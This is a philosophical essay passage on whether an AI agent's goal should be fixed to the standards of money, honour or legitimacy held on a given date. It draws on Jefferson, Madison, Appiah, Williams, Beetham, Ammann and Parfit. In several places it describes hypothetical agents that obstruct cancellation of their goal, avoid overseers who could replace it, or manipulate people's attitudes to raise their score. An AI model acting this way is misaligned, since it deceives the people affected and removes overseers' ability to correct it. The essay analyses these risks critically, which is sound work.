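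He illustrated the danger with a loan. Suppose one generation of French people borrows from Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12.5% a year forever after that. At 5% compound interest, a loan of 100 grows to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12.6, so the terms are roughly fair to the lenders. But the generation that borrows can spend the money on a feast and leave later generations to pay.

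Jefferson argued that a later generation can't easily repeal a law it dislikes, because factions capture assemblies, bribes corrupt them and the people have trouble meeting to state their will. If a law expires by itself, no one has to overcome these obstacles. He also applied the principle to perpetual gifts to churches, hospitals and colleges, and thought that a nation could put such gifts to new uses.

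In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living inherit the earth with the improvements the dead have made, and in return owe the dead some respect for their wishes. A debt can also benefit later generations, for example if it pays for repelling an invader. Madison proposed checking that the burdens passed on are no greater than the benefits. The Genoese feast would fail this test, but the American debt from the war of independence might well pass.

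Madison also worried that property would lose value as laws neared their expiry dates, since most property rights depend on legislation, and that those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. The obstacles Jefferson saw to repeal would also hinder renewal, and a failed renewal could leave the country with no law at all. Madison preferred the usual view that people tacitly accept existing laws unless they object. Still, he liked Jefferson's principle as a warning against burdening later generations, and would have been glad to see the United States adopt it in that spirit.

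Madison seems to have the stronger argument about debts and property, because people can't plan their lives around rules that keep lapsing. But Jefferson's point about repeal applies especially to a frozen goal. If the goal lasts until somebody cancels it, the agent may be among the interests that obstruct the cancellation. An expiry date removes that problem but brings back Madison's, because an agent that cares about what happens after that date has a reason to influence what replaces the goal. Silence also counts for little as tacit consent if the agent has kept people from learning that they had something to object to.

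### Goals without a court

Judges decided whether the railroad owed $22.50 or $38.10 and what "comercio" meant, rather than leaving those questions to the railroad and Nicaragua. A court also overruled four trustees who wanted to spend a donor's money differently. In each case, judges could reinterpret an old text in light of a change and hear from people who would lose by the new interpretation. An agent with a fixed goal may have no such overseer. The person who set the goal may have died or stopped paying attention, and the townspeople it affects may have no way to complain.

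If the agent were told to interpret its goal as a sensible court would, it would be judging its own case, with a reason to prefer whichever interpretation gave it the higher total. It would also be acting on its interpretation all the time, whereas an old treaty does little harm while nobody relies on it. The investor's agent might spend all its good money on obsolete notes before anyone noticed.

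Even where courts exist, a powerful party can try to escape them. Stone noted that the US government could avoid gold clause claims by withdrawing its consent to be sued over them. In 2001, Nicaragua declared that it no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's authority over disputes about treaties from before the end of 1901, which would have included the treaty of 1858. The next year, Nicaragua agreed to suspend the declaration for three years, and Costa Rica promised not to sue during that time. Costa Rica filed its case as soon as the three years were over. An agent with a frozen goal could have a similar reason to avoid an overseer who could replace the goal, just as the agent on the board of rocks and diamonds kept away from the user.

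## The cost when attitudes improve

A currency reform leaves nobody mistaken about the past, since the old notes really were money until parliament replaced them. Status and legitimacy are different. A whole society can be wrong about whom to honour or whose marriages to recognise, and it can be wrong on the very day someone sets a goal. The moral argument against the frozen reading starts from that possibility:

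1. At any date, some shared attitudes about who deserves status, and about which powers and marriages are legitimate, are mistaken.
2. A goal fixed to that date's standard inherits the mistakes.
3. When people later correct the mistakes, the correction does not reach the goal.
4. So the longer an agent pursues the goal, the more it may pursue what people have rightly come to reject.

The first premise generalises from past errors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built powerful AI systems, they might have given them many values that people today find unethical. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says that humanity's moral development is unlikely to be complete and that moral catastrophes may be happening now. We can accept the premise without identifying which attitudes are mistaken, just as an author can believe every sentence in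 a book and still expect it to contain an error. Claiming that we have now corrected the last mistake does not answer the premise, because earlier generations could have claimed the same with equal confidence.

The second premise holds if the goal fixes the rule or the judges, because the goal then inherits their errors, but not if it fixes the concept of rightful power. Goals about money inherit few moral errors, since a list of valid banknotes reflects few moral opinions. *ProgressGym* (2024) applies a similar argument to AI systems that learn from people's ratings, and warns that they absorb the raters' biases and moral blind spots.

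On the frozen reading, the third premise is true by definition as long as the goal stands. Correcting a misreading of the old rule doesn't help if the rule itself is wrong, and there may be nobody who can replace the goal.

The conclusion is only that the agent "may" pursue what people rightly reject. How likely that is depends on how much attitudes change and whether they improve.

### Duels and bound feet

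In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied large changes in what brings honour. In an interview with Big Think, he defined honour as an entitlement to respect, governed by a code, so the code is a criterion for a kind of status. The book's main cases are duelling, foot-binding and the Atlantic slave trade. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How to stamp out evil*, Appiah holds that the campaigns against them succeeded by appealing to honour rather than to right and wrong.

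In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then Britain's prime minister, fought a duel with Lord Winchilsea over an insult. Some critics thought the duel was beneath Wellington's dignity and that he should have treated the insult with contempt. The Independent's review of *The Honour Code* reports that in the 1830s the gentry came to see duelling as dishonourable and even laughable. It attributes the change to men from the lower orders taking up duelling, which meant it no longer marked out gentlemen, and to democratic reform, which had weakened the gentry's power to live outside the law. Wellington himself joined an anti-duelling society.

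Suppose that in 1800 someone gave an agent the goal of standing high among British gentlemen, and defined high standing by that year's code. The agent would have to issue a challenge to a duel whenever a gentleman seriously insulted it. By 1850 everyone it challenged would laugh at it, but it would keep issuing challenges because they would still count as honourable under the 1800 code.

A review in The New York Review of Books objects that Appiah does not say where the new kind of honour came from or why it lasted, and suggests that old moral and legal arguments gained force from changes in social class and public opinion. The agent's difficulty is the same whatever caused the change, but the cause affects whether we should call the change a correction. Gentlemen who gave up duelling because their social inferiors had taken it up had not discovered that it was wrong, even if the new code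 was better because fewer men died.

Foot-binding ended even faster. Big Think's *How to Change Society* gives figures from the political scientist Gerry Mackie for a large group of rural families south of Beijing. Of the women born before 1890, 99% had bound feet, and of those born after 1919, none did. Appiah emphasises shame about how the custom made China look abroad, and the campaign of the scholar Kang Youwei. Mackie instead explains foot-binding as a convention of the marriage market. Each family bound its daughters' feet because it expected other families to want brides with bound feet, so no family could safely stop alone. Reformers solved this by forming associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Families in an association could then stop together, because their daughters would still find husbands.

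If Mackie is right, a mother could have thought footbinding dreadful and bound her daughter's feet anyway. In Big Think's *Can Individuals Spark a Moral Revolution?*, Appiah says of one such custom that everybody knew it was crazy and went ahead with it. So a frozen goal may preserve a criterion that few people liked even when it was in force. An agent with the goal of making girls marriageable by the standard of 1880 would keep binding feet after the bridegrooms' families had stopped wanting it.

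### Two series of polls

Gallup, the American polling company, has tracked attitudes to interracial and same-sex marriage for decades. The figures come from its *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

| Attitude of US adults | First reading | Highest reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of marriage between Black and White people | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | 94% (2021) |
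| Think same-sex marriage should be legal | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022 and 2023) | 65% (2026) |

*Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll 2007) notes that Gallup changed the wording of its question about interracial marriage as the accepted terms for Black people changed. Different wording can shift answers a little, but it can't plausibly explain a 90-point rise in approval.

Deaths among older people explain only part of the change in attitudes. Nearly everyone who was 50 or older in 2021 was already an adult in 1991, when approval was highest among people under 30, at 64%. In 2021, 91% of those aged 50 or older approved. Unless deaths and migration changed the makeup of that generation a great deal, many of its members must have changed their minds. A goal fixed to the views of adults in 1991 would therefore, thirty years later, have used some people's old views to overrule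 their current ones.

The US Supreme Court legalised interracial marriage throughout the country in 1967. The next year, 20% of adults approved of it and 73% disapproved, and Gallup did not find majority approval until 1997. Suppose an agent was given the goal in 1958 of supporting legitimate marriages. If the goal defined legitimacy by majority opinion in 1958, the agent would still turn interracial couples away. If the goal followed current majority opinion, the agent would have started to support them in about 1997. If the goal fixed the legal procedure for deciding which marriages are valid, the agent would have started in 1967.

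Overall support for same-sex marriage has recently fallen by six points. The fall is mostly among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. The 2026 survey of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of four points (Gallup, 2026). If the earlier survey had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, so the overall fall is only just outside it.

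Other polls make a real decline more likely. Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* reports that the Public Religion Research Institute found that support fell from 69% in 2022 to 65%. An Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026 put support at only 54%, but 13% of its respondents were "not sure", and opposition was 32%, the same as in Gallup's poll. Lawmakers in at least 11 states have also introduced measures that call for a ban on same-sex marriage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026), though most made little progress.

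### From change to progress

The polls show that attitudes changed, but not that they improved. Somebody who thinks same-sex couples have a right to marry will call the rise from 27% to 71% progress and the fall to 65% a step back. Tony Perkins, president of the socially conservative Family Research Council, would presumably welcome the fall. He argues that detaching marriage from the union of a man and a woman makes it harder to explain why mothers and fathers matter. Perkins and a supporter of same-sex marriage can agree on every figure in the table, so they would have to settle their disagreement by arguing about what marriage is for and whom a ban harms.

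Such arguments seem to depend on there being a right answer about who deserves honour or whose marriage is legitimate. If people's attitudes alone determine this, "progress" may mean only that attitudes have moved closer to ours, since we would be judging the past by our own. A gentleman of 1750 could likewise have concluded that attitudes had improved as they approached his. On this view the first premise is false, because the attitudes of 1958 were different from ours but not mistaken.

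Moral realists, who hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, will reject this. They will say the terrible pain that foot-binding caused girls was a reason against it even when everyone in the village approved. Many non-realists will also find that hard to deny. But the first premise requires only a theory on which a whole society can be wrong by one of its own standards, and such a theory need not be realist.

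### What we would value on reflection

The American philosopher David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, offers one such theory, on which something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. López de Sa explains the terms. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we are acquainted with the thing in imagination as fully as possible. "We" means the people whose dispositions to value match the speaker's on the matter in question.

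Under Lewis's theory, a whole community can be wrong about what is valuable. If people in a town look down on nurses but have never vividly imagined nurses' work, they may be disposed to value that work once they do. If so, they are already mistaken by their own standard, and a goal that fixes their present attitudes preserves the mistake. But if they would still look down on nurses however well they understood nursing, the theory gives no reason to call them mistaken by that standard. And if groups would differ even after full reflection, something may be a value for one group and not for another.

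Lewis calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's name for it, "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Lewis says the theory does not quite imply that other things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admits that it comes "too close for comfort".

Moral Twin Earth is a thought experiment that tests how much authority our actual attitudes have. In the original version, by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, a planet resembles ours except that its people's use of moral words depends on different features of actions. For example, our use of "good" might depend on an action's consequences, and theirs on duties. Most readers feel that we would disagree with them about what is good, not just use the same word with different meanings.

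López de Sa changes the example to ask what is good on the other planet. Suppose that, on full reflection, we would value a particular lie that a friend tells. On the other planet we care more about duty, and would not value the lie however carefully we thought about it. López de Sa's intuition is that the lie isn't good there, so what is good depends on the dispositions people have in each situation. A realist will say that the lie is just as good there as here, and that the people there can't recognize this.

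Part of López de Sa's argument is that we expect people who reflect properly and have enough willpower to want what is good. If goodness is tied to our dispositions as they actually are, people with different dispositions could reflect perfectly and still have no desire for what is good, which López de Sa finds hard to believe. A fixed standard of honour can have the same result, since after a few generations the most thoughtful people in the town might have no inclination to honour anyone who meets it.

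These examples give little support to privileging the attitudes we happen to have. If López de Sa is right, later people with different considered attitudes are not mistaken, and the frozen reading applies somebody else's standard to them. Rigidification ties the definition to us "as we actually are", which gives our attitudes authority over theirs without giving any reason why they should have it. The people of the other planet could add the same words with the same right, and so could the 94% of Americans who disapproved of interracial marriage in 1958.

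Dropping the phrase creates a risk of manipulation. If what is good depends on what people would value on reflection at the time, an agent that changed what they would value would change what is good, not just what people believe is good. This is the same problem the investor has with money, although considered values are presumably harder to change than shopkeepers' habits.

Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that Lewis's theory captures what we ordinarily mean by value. Lewis claimed that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value, and asked for a detailed story of how they could. Svavarsdóttir thinks that theology could supply one, and also describes someone who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this is of great value. Lewis's theory might still be a good proposal for how we *should* use the word.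 Someone who sets a goal can adopt it as such a proposal, because a goal can stipulate its own standard.

### Changed values and changed opinions

The argument so far treats a better attitude as a corrected mistake. Klenk and van de Poel (2023), in *Not a Good Fix*, point out that values themselves may change, which differs from a change in people's opinions about them. Their example is the Junkers G.38, a 1930s airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. It was an excellent civil aircraft then but would be a bad one now, because it was deafening and held so few people. The value of the aircraft has changed and opinions have followed, so today's experts don't think the experts of the 1930s made a mistake.

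The town's attitude to nurses could change in either way. Suppose nurses mainly changed bedding when the goal was set, but now run intensive care wards. Then the town is right to honour them today, and it made no mistake by not honouring them before. Alternatively, suppose nurses always did skilled and difficult work, and the town ignored it because most of them were poor women. Then the old attitude was already a mistake when the goal was set.

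A frozen goal misses the improvement whether its standard was right when it was set or was already wrong because it contained a prejudice. Choosing a more recent date helps only in the first case, where the standard goes out of date gradually and a recent one will usually be close enough. In the second, resetting the date carries the prejudice forward until people give it up.

To tell the cases apart, we can ask whether the people of the time were mistaken. Nearly everyone today would say that the Americans of 1958 were mistaken about interracial marriage and that the aircraft experts were not. But that judgement depends on our present attitudes, so anyone who suspects that "progress" only means "closer to us" will not accept it as evidence.

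Klenk and van de Poel mainly criticise the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory that, for some kinds of thing, what the thing is determines the standards for a good one. Learning what an umbrella is, for instance, means learning what makes an umbrella good. They object that if standards define a kind, changing them produces a new kind. But low environmental impact has become a standard for a good civil aircraft, and we still recognise civil aircraft as the same kind of thing.

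Their objection also counts against defending the frozen reading by saying that the honour nurses now receive is different from the honour named in the goal, so the agent isn't missing anything. The townspeople would say they had changed their minds about who deserves honour, not that they had stopped honouring people and taken up some other practice. If the defence were right, they also couldn't disagree with their grandparents about who deserves honour. Klenk and van de Poel make a similar point with R. M. Hare's example of a missionary among cannibals who use "good" to praise brutal people. If the cannibals merely meant something else by the word, they and the missionary would have nothing to argue about, but they clearly do.

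### When attitudes get worse

A goal that doesn't change when attitudes improve also doesn't change when they get worse. If a republic's citizens gradually come to approve of imprisoning critics, a council with a fixed rule against it will not follow them. Anyone who considers the fall in support for same-sex marriage a decline should think that a goal fixed in 2022 has a better standard than one that follows opinion today, though someone who agrees with Perkins might prefer a goal fixed in 1996.

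Let *p* be the probability that the next large change in attitudes is an improvement, *b* the benefit of following an improvement, and *c* the harm of following a decline. An agent that ignores the change gets neither the benefit nor the harm, so following it is better on average if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the benefit and harm are equal, *p* must be more than ½. If the harm is three times the benefit, *p* must be more than ¾.

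Someone who thinks the last two centuries brought great moral progress may put *p* quite high. But people mostly brought about those changes by arguing, campaigning and living alongside one another. Foot-binding, for example, ended partly because parents formed associations against it. Such changes are weak evidence for a high *p* when a capable agent, like the one with the paper slips, gains by changing attitudes in whatever direction raises its score.

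*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that the goals we give AI systems should change as we discover moral mistakes, but that letting those goals drift unintentionally would be a serious error. Following that advice requires some way to tell whether a change corrects a moral mistake or is unintended drift, and fixing the goal to the standards of a particular date doesn't provide one.

### Whether obstructing change is itself a harm

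The cost discussed so far is that the agent pursues the wrong things. The researcher Nora Ammann argues that there is a further cost if people can no longer change their values in legitimate ways. Ammann first considers the doubt that, even if some changes of value are perfectly acceptable, preventing them isn't necessarily wrong. A library that stocks no poetry may stop someone from coming to love poetry, but we would not usually say that it had wronged them.

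Ammann answers by imagining a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they value, such as learning an instrument in the hope of coming to love music. We would call that society authoritarian because it interferes arbitrarily with people's lives and denies them a say in what sort of people they become. Ammann adds that we would want others to have the freedom to take up such pursuits if we want it ourselves, and that we would choose to protect that freedom if we didn't know our position in society.

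Ammann also borrows an argument that John Stuart Mill used to defend free speech. We have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so although we should act on our best present understanding, we should also protect our ability to change our minds. Those past errors also support the first premise, which implies that a fixed goal probably contains mistakes. Mill's argument adds that we should be especially careful not to damage whatever lets us find them.

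This damage can happen without anyone intending it. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*. What we value guides what we notice, so when we replace a rich value with an explicit measure, we limit our attention more sharply to what the measure counts. It leaves out some of what we cared about, and because we no longer attend to those things, we are less likely to notice the omission. The measure then becomes hard to replace. Students who concentrate on their grade average, for example, may neglect curiosity and eventually stop missing it.

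Ammann thinks capable AI systems would strengthen this effect. A person reading job applications sometimes learns from an unexpected candidate that the firm was looking for the wrong thing. A system that scores applications by the firm's existing criteria ranks candidates more consistently but never reveals that the criteria are wrong. As the system takes over more of the work, the firm has fewer chances to improve its criteria.

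Unlike lock-in, value collapse can occur when nobody gains from it. If a town let an agent award all its prizes from a frozen list of honourable occupations that left out nursing, people might stop noticing nurses. Ammann acknowledges that explicit measures are useful because they let us compare and combine information, and doesn't claim that they always narrow attention. Technology might even help people refine their values.

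The more power the agent has, the more serious the obstruction is. A single agent that follows an old code of honour doesn't stop anyone else from thinking differently. But an agent that hires, teaches or awards honours for a whole town could have a large effect even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

One reader objected to Ammann that we don't want our final values, the things we value for their own sake, to change at all. The reader thought that welcome changes are only to our instrumental values, which are about the means to those ends. Our views on how to organise society should change, for example, but only because they serve deeper values that should not. The reader accepted that real people confuse their final and instrumental values, and thought that we should try to find out what our final values are and then keep them.

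The objection does little to support freezing a criterion for money, status or legitimacy. The investor wants money for what it buys, and the founders wanted elections on time to get a government that answers to its citizens. By the reader's own principle, criteria like these should be free to change, and only the purposes behind them should stay fixed. The reader also treats values about how our other values should change as final, so a goal that followed the proposal would have to fix something like a procedure for revision.

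People also probably cannot identify their final values in advance. Someone may learn the violin to please a parent and come to love music for its own sake. If only the values held before the first lesson count as final, the love of music is either not a final value or a change that nobody should have wanted. The person may have had a deeper value all along, perhaps an openness to beauty, that music turned out to satisfy, but a value that general gives an agent very little guidance. Whoever made it specific enough to act on would have to decide before the lessons began whether music counted.

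## Telling legitimate change from manipulation

Freezing a criterion means rejecting every later change to it, while using the current reading means accepting them all, so neither rule requires anyone to find out how a change came about. That makes both rules easy to apply, but it is also why neither gave the investor the right total in both cases, the lawful reform and the manipulation. Someone who could always recognise a legitimate change would accept only those changes and need neither rule. The case for freezing therefore depends partly on how well people can tell legitimate changes from manipulation.

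AI researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that keeping a system from manipulating the preferences it serves would require an account of which changes to those preferences are legitimate.

### Williams on power that produces its own acceptance

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, took it as an axiom that might does not imply right. A state that coerces people, and also tells them it would be wrong to fight back, owes them a justification. If they accept the one it offers, that seems to count in the state's favour, but coercion can train people to accept coercion. Williams therefore endorsed what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power that the justification is supposed to support produced the acceptance.

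In the earlier example, a campaign convinced citizens that their government has the right to imprison its critics. If the campaign succeeded because the critics were already in prison, by Williams's principle the citizens' approval is no evidence that the government's power is justified. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes the danger this principle guards against, that people's willingness to accept a regime may simply be a product of the regime's power.

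Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power, and he discusses this further in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Teachers use their power over pupils to get them to believe that seven eights are fifty-six, but that is no reason to doubt the arithmetic. Williams therefore proposed asking instead whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

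He imagines disadvantaged people who believe their society is just, then notice that they believe it only because members of the more powerful group taught them to. They also notice that these instructors get their authority from the social order itself, so the instructors are a good source on its justice only if it really is just. The instructors' belief in their own authority is easy to explain whether or not they deserve it. The lessons therefore give nobody a reason to think the society is just. Arithmetic is different, because people would have little reason to teach it unless it was probably true, and pupils learn other ways to check it from the lessons themselves.

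The answer depends on how we imagine people judging what they learn. Almost any belief will survive if they judge entirely by their present beliefs, but if they judge by ours, we are only applying our own standard. Williams suggests imagining a gradual process of criticism that starts from what they believe now. That seems right, but people could dispute the result in the same ways as the townspeople's imagined verdict on the heart surgeon.

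Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is an epistemic criterion, and so fits badly with Williams's aim of drawing political norms from political life itself. For goals about money and status this may be an advantage, since an epistemic criterion can apply even where, as with the investor's agent, nobody is coerced. Excluding from an agent's score all acceptance that the agent produced would be too strict, because a physician who cures half the town also produces the town's esteem. Williams's question separates the cases better. The physician's neighbours would go on admiring the physician if they understood that their admiration came from real cures, but would stop if they learned that the cures were invented.

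The question works less well for money, because a convention can survive even when everyone knows that a trick started it. A shopkeeper who discovers that the agent planted the news stories still has a good reason to take its tokens, as long as other shops do. Even if every shopkeeper found out on the same day, they might all keep using the tokens to avoid the trouble of changing back.

### Beetham on belief and justification

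In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham called Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". If a government is legitimate whenever people believe it is, rulers can gain legitimacy through public relations. The communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because of poor publicity rather than anything wrong with how they ruled.

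Beetham's alternative is that power is legitimate when it *can be justified* in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not anyone has yet drawn the conclusion. His example is Britain's voting system. He argues that it was losing legitimacy because its results matched the votes less and less, in a society that believed elections should represent the voters. People's beliefs had not changed, and the weakness was there before they acknowledged it. (Justification is only one part of Beetham's account. Power must also follow established rules, and people must show consent through actions such as voting or swearing an oath.)

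This difference matters for the council that has persuaded citizens to approve of postponed elections. If the citizens still believe that a government must answer to voters and that nobody should be the judge in their own case, their own principles don't support their belief that the government is legitimate. To satisfy Beetham's condition, the council would have to change those principles too, which is harder. Beetham notes that even regimes with almost total control of information have often met general scepticism, because people check what they hear against their own experience.

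A patient council might still change citizens' deeper principles. Beetham also holds that no society forms its beliefs independently of its power structure, and that an arrangement can create the evidence in its own favour. If a society trains only some people to lead, for example, they will become better at it, which then seems to justify training only them. Once the council has changed the principles, postponed elections really are justifiable in terms of what citizens believe. Insisting on the principles citizens held when the founders set the goal would be another frozen standard. Beetham wanted social scientists to judge each society's power relations by that society's own beliefs, and present beliefs are the right ones for that purpose, but he was not trying to detect manipulation.

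### Ammann on who determined the change

In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays, Ammann judges a change in values by how it happened rather than by whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standard people would use to judge the result. The test is how far people determined the process themselves and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference between legitimate change and manipulation. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts, and could give up at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever videos an online service recommends and after a few weeks is obsessed with jazz. Ammann counts Daniel's change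 as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between, because nobody forced Finley to watch, but the company chose the videos for its own profit and may have exploited a weakness for compulsive viewing.

One reader of Ammann's essay objected that someone might freely take a medicine without knowing that it will cause schizophrenia, so free choice isn't enough if people don't know what they are choosing. Another compared some good changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse such a change before and after it, even though they couldn't have turned back. Ammann accepts that the test will sometimes rule out good changes, but prefers this to the much worse outcomes that might follow from no longer requiring legitimacy.

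For social kinds such as money, status or legitimacy, we would also have to ask whether people *together* could have stopped or reversed the change, for instance through an election or a public debate in which they heard both sides. Individual free choice is not enough, since each shopkeeper may freely decide to accept the agent's tokens and still have no say in which currency the town ends up with.

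A test of this kind is hard to apply to real cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. It mostly measured the *potential* for these effects, since a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does afterwards. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects more often than average. But some users who sent messages the AI had written for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval at the time is therefore poor evidence that an influence was legitimate.

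### A paid campaign, a school and a set of true reports

Suppose the town's nurses pay for a campaign to persuade people to honour nurses as well as physicians. The nurses stand to gain, but the campaign passes all three tests fairly easily. They had little power for it to justify, and if the posters accurately described work residents can see for themselves, finding out who paid for them would give residents no reason to change their minds. Residents already honour people who heal the sick, so their own beliefs support honouring nurses. They didn't ask for the campaign, but they can ignore it or argue back.

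Now suppose ministers use public money to campaign for longer terms in office. The posters may be just as accurate and cost just as much, but the ministers are using their power to persuade people that it is justified. Williams's principle gives a reason for suspicion, which would be weaker if opponents had the same funds and citizens then voted. It would be a mistake to ban every campaign that benefits its sponsors, because the people who suffer under a bad criterion often have the most reason to campaign against it.

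Schooling is harder to judge because pupils don't choose to attend and can't easily leave. A strict version of Ammann's test would therefore count against much of what compulsory schools do. Ammann calls the test provisional and wants to examine it against cases from parenting and education. Williams is more lenient. He thinks a good teacher replaces compulsion with other powers of persuasion, and he calls much successful education "a benign form of seduction".

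Suppose the status-seeking agent pays for the town's school, where one lesson teaches pupils to listen to music and another teaches them that the owners of large houses deserve honour. The pupils can find out for themselves whether the music is worth hearing, but they can't check the lesson about houses in this way. The agent's interest is also enough to explain why the school teaches that lesson, so by Williams's reasoning the pupils would have grounds to give the belief up. Whether Beetham's condition is met depends on whose beliefs we use. By the time the pupils are adults, their beliefs support honouring the owners. Their parents' beliefs don't, but if we used those, we might also have to rule out a lesson that taught children to respect a group their parents despised.

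In the last case, the council convinces citizens that elections are dangerous without false statements or compulsion. It publishes accurate reports of elections that led to riots and leaves out the peaceful ones. Williams observes in the same book that a history can be the wrong story even if every statement in it is true. He also thinks the idea of a complete list of the facts makes no sense, so we can't solve the problem by requiring the council to leave nothing out.

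Citizens read these reports freely and could stop at any time, but they can't correct for omissions they don't know about. Their beliefs justify a postponement if we include the belief that elections are dangerous, but perhaps not once we correct that belief. Williams's question works best here. We would show the citizens the missing reports, explain that the council chose the others for their effect, and see whether they still approve. But this requires someone who knows what the council left out, and a capable agent may be the only one who does. An overseer could at least ask whether the agent would have chosen different facts if the ones it chose had lowered its score.

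### The young Russian's promise

If manipulation changed people's attitudes, it seems reasonable to go back to the earlier ones. It is less clear that earlier attitudes can have authority if they changed without manipulation.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks for her consent, and she has to decide whether she should still refuse.

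Parfit compares two simpler cases. If you promise never to give me cigarettes, you may be right to refuse when I beg, because addiction clouds my judgement. But if a general orders an attack at dawn, tells the troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Most of us think that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him, whatever the promise was. So if the husband's mind is sound, the wife can think she is still bound only if the man she made her promise to is, in a sense, no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this view natural, since the young man regarded his ideals as essential to who he was.

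Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that Parfit applies his view inconsistently. On that view, one self's promise can't bind another, yet the young man has signed away land that his later self would inherit. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, and if she is a new self too, the promise no longer binds her. If her husband's early self has in effect died, she may be his widow rather than his wife.

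Beck's objection is stronger when the earlier attitudes belong to a town or a republic, for Jefferson's reason: many of the people living under the founders' standard in fifty years will never have agreed to it. The objection is weaker for the investor, who owns both the money and the agent. If the investor sincerely decides to follow the new currency, the case is like the general's, and the agent should obey the later instruction. If the agent has tricked the investor into approving the tokens, the case is more like the smoker's.

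Even for one person, then, the authority of an earlier attitude seems to depend on how the person came to change it. Korsgaard gives a reason in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, arguing that people can change drastically and remain the same person if they bring about the change themselves, but not if wholly external forces impose it. Someone who takes a drug because they genuinely want to be braver still brings about the change themselves. On this view, the wife should want to know whether her husband reasoned his way out of socialism or somebody else imposed the change on him. Korsgaard concedes that some cases are hard to classify, such as a person transformed by a tragedy.

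Parfit also explains why the date of an attitude can't settle how much weight it deserves. People can usually ignore a past desire if they have rejected the ideal behind it, unless they regard their change of mind as a corruption. They should give more weight to their later ideals if they expect to grow wiser, and to their earlier ones if they expect to grow less wise. Parfit thinks neither expectation is generally more reasonable, and remarks that many poets get worse at selecting their own poems.

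The young Russian had a preference about how his preferences should change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that such preferences matter, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. The Russian might have done better to tell his wife which causes of a change of heart she should respect, instead of asking her to reject them all.

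### When an imperfect test is worth using

None of the three tests is reliable, but an unreliable test can still be better than none. Suppose somebody must decide, each time the criterion changes, whether the goal should follow. Let

- *m* be the share of changes that are manipulative;
- *h* be the harm of accepting a manipulative change;
- *k* be the harm of blocking a legitimate one;
- *f* be the share of legitimate changes that the test wrongly blocks;
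- *u* be the share of manipulative changes that the test wrongly accepts.

If correct decisions cost nothing, the average loss per change is:

- (1 − *m*)*k* for rejecting every change;
- *mh* for accepting every change;
- *muh* + (1 − *m*)*fk* for using the test.

Rejecting everything is better than accepting everything when (1 − *m*)*k* < *mh*, that is, when *m* > *k* / (*h* + *k*). The earlier comparison of improvements and declines had a threshold of the same form, but *m* measures something else, because a manipulated change can be an improvement and a free people can make their standards worse.

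Suppose accepting a manipulation does 30 units of harm and blocking a legitimate change does 10. Rejecting every change then does less harm than accepting every change if more than a quarter of them are manipulative. Suppose also that the test blocks 20% of legitimate changes and misses 30% of manipulations.

| Share of changes that are manipulative | Reject all | Accept all | Use the test | Lowest loss |
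|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.35 | Accept all |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 3.4 | Use the test |
| 40% | 6 | 12 | 4.8 | Use the test |
| 60% | 4 | 18 | 6.2 | Reject all |

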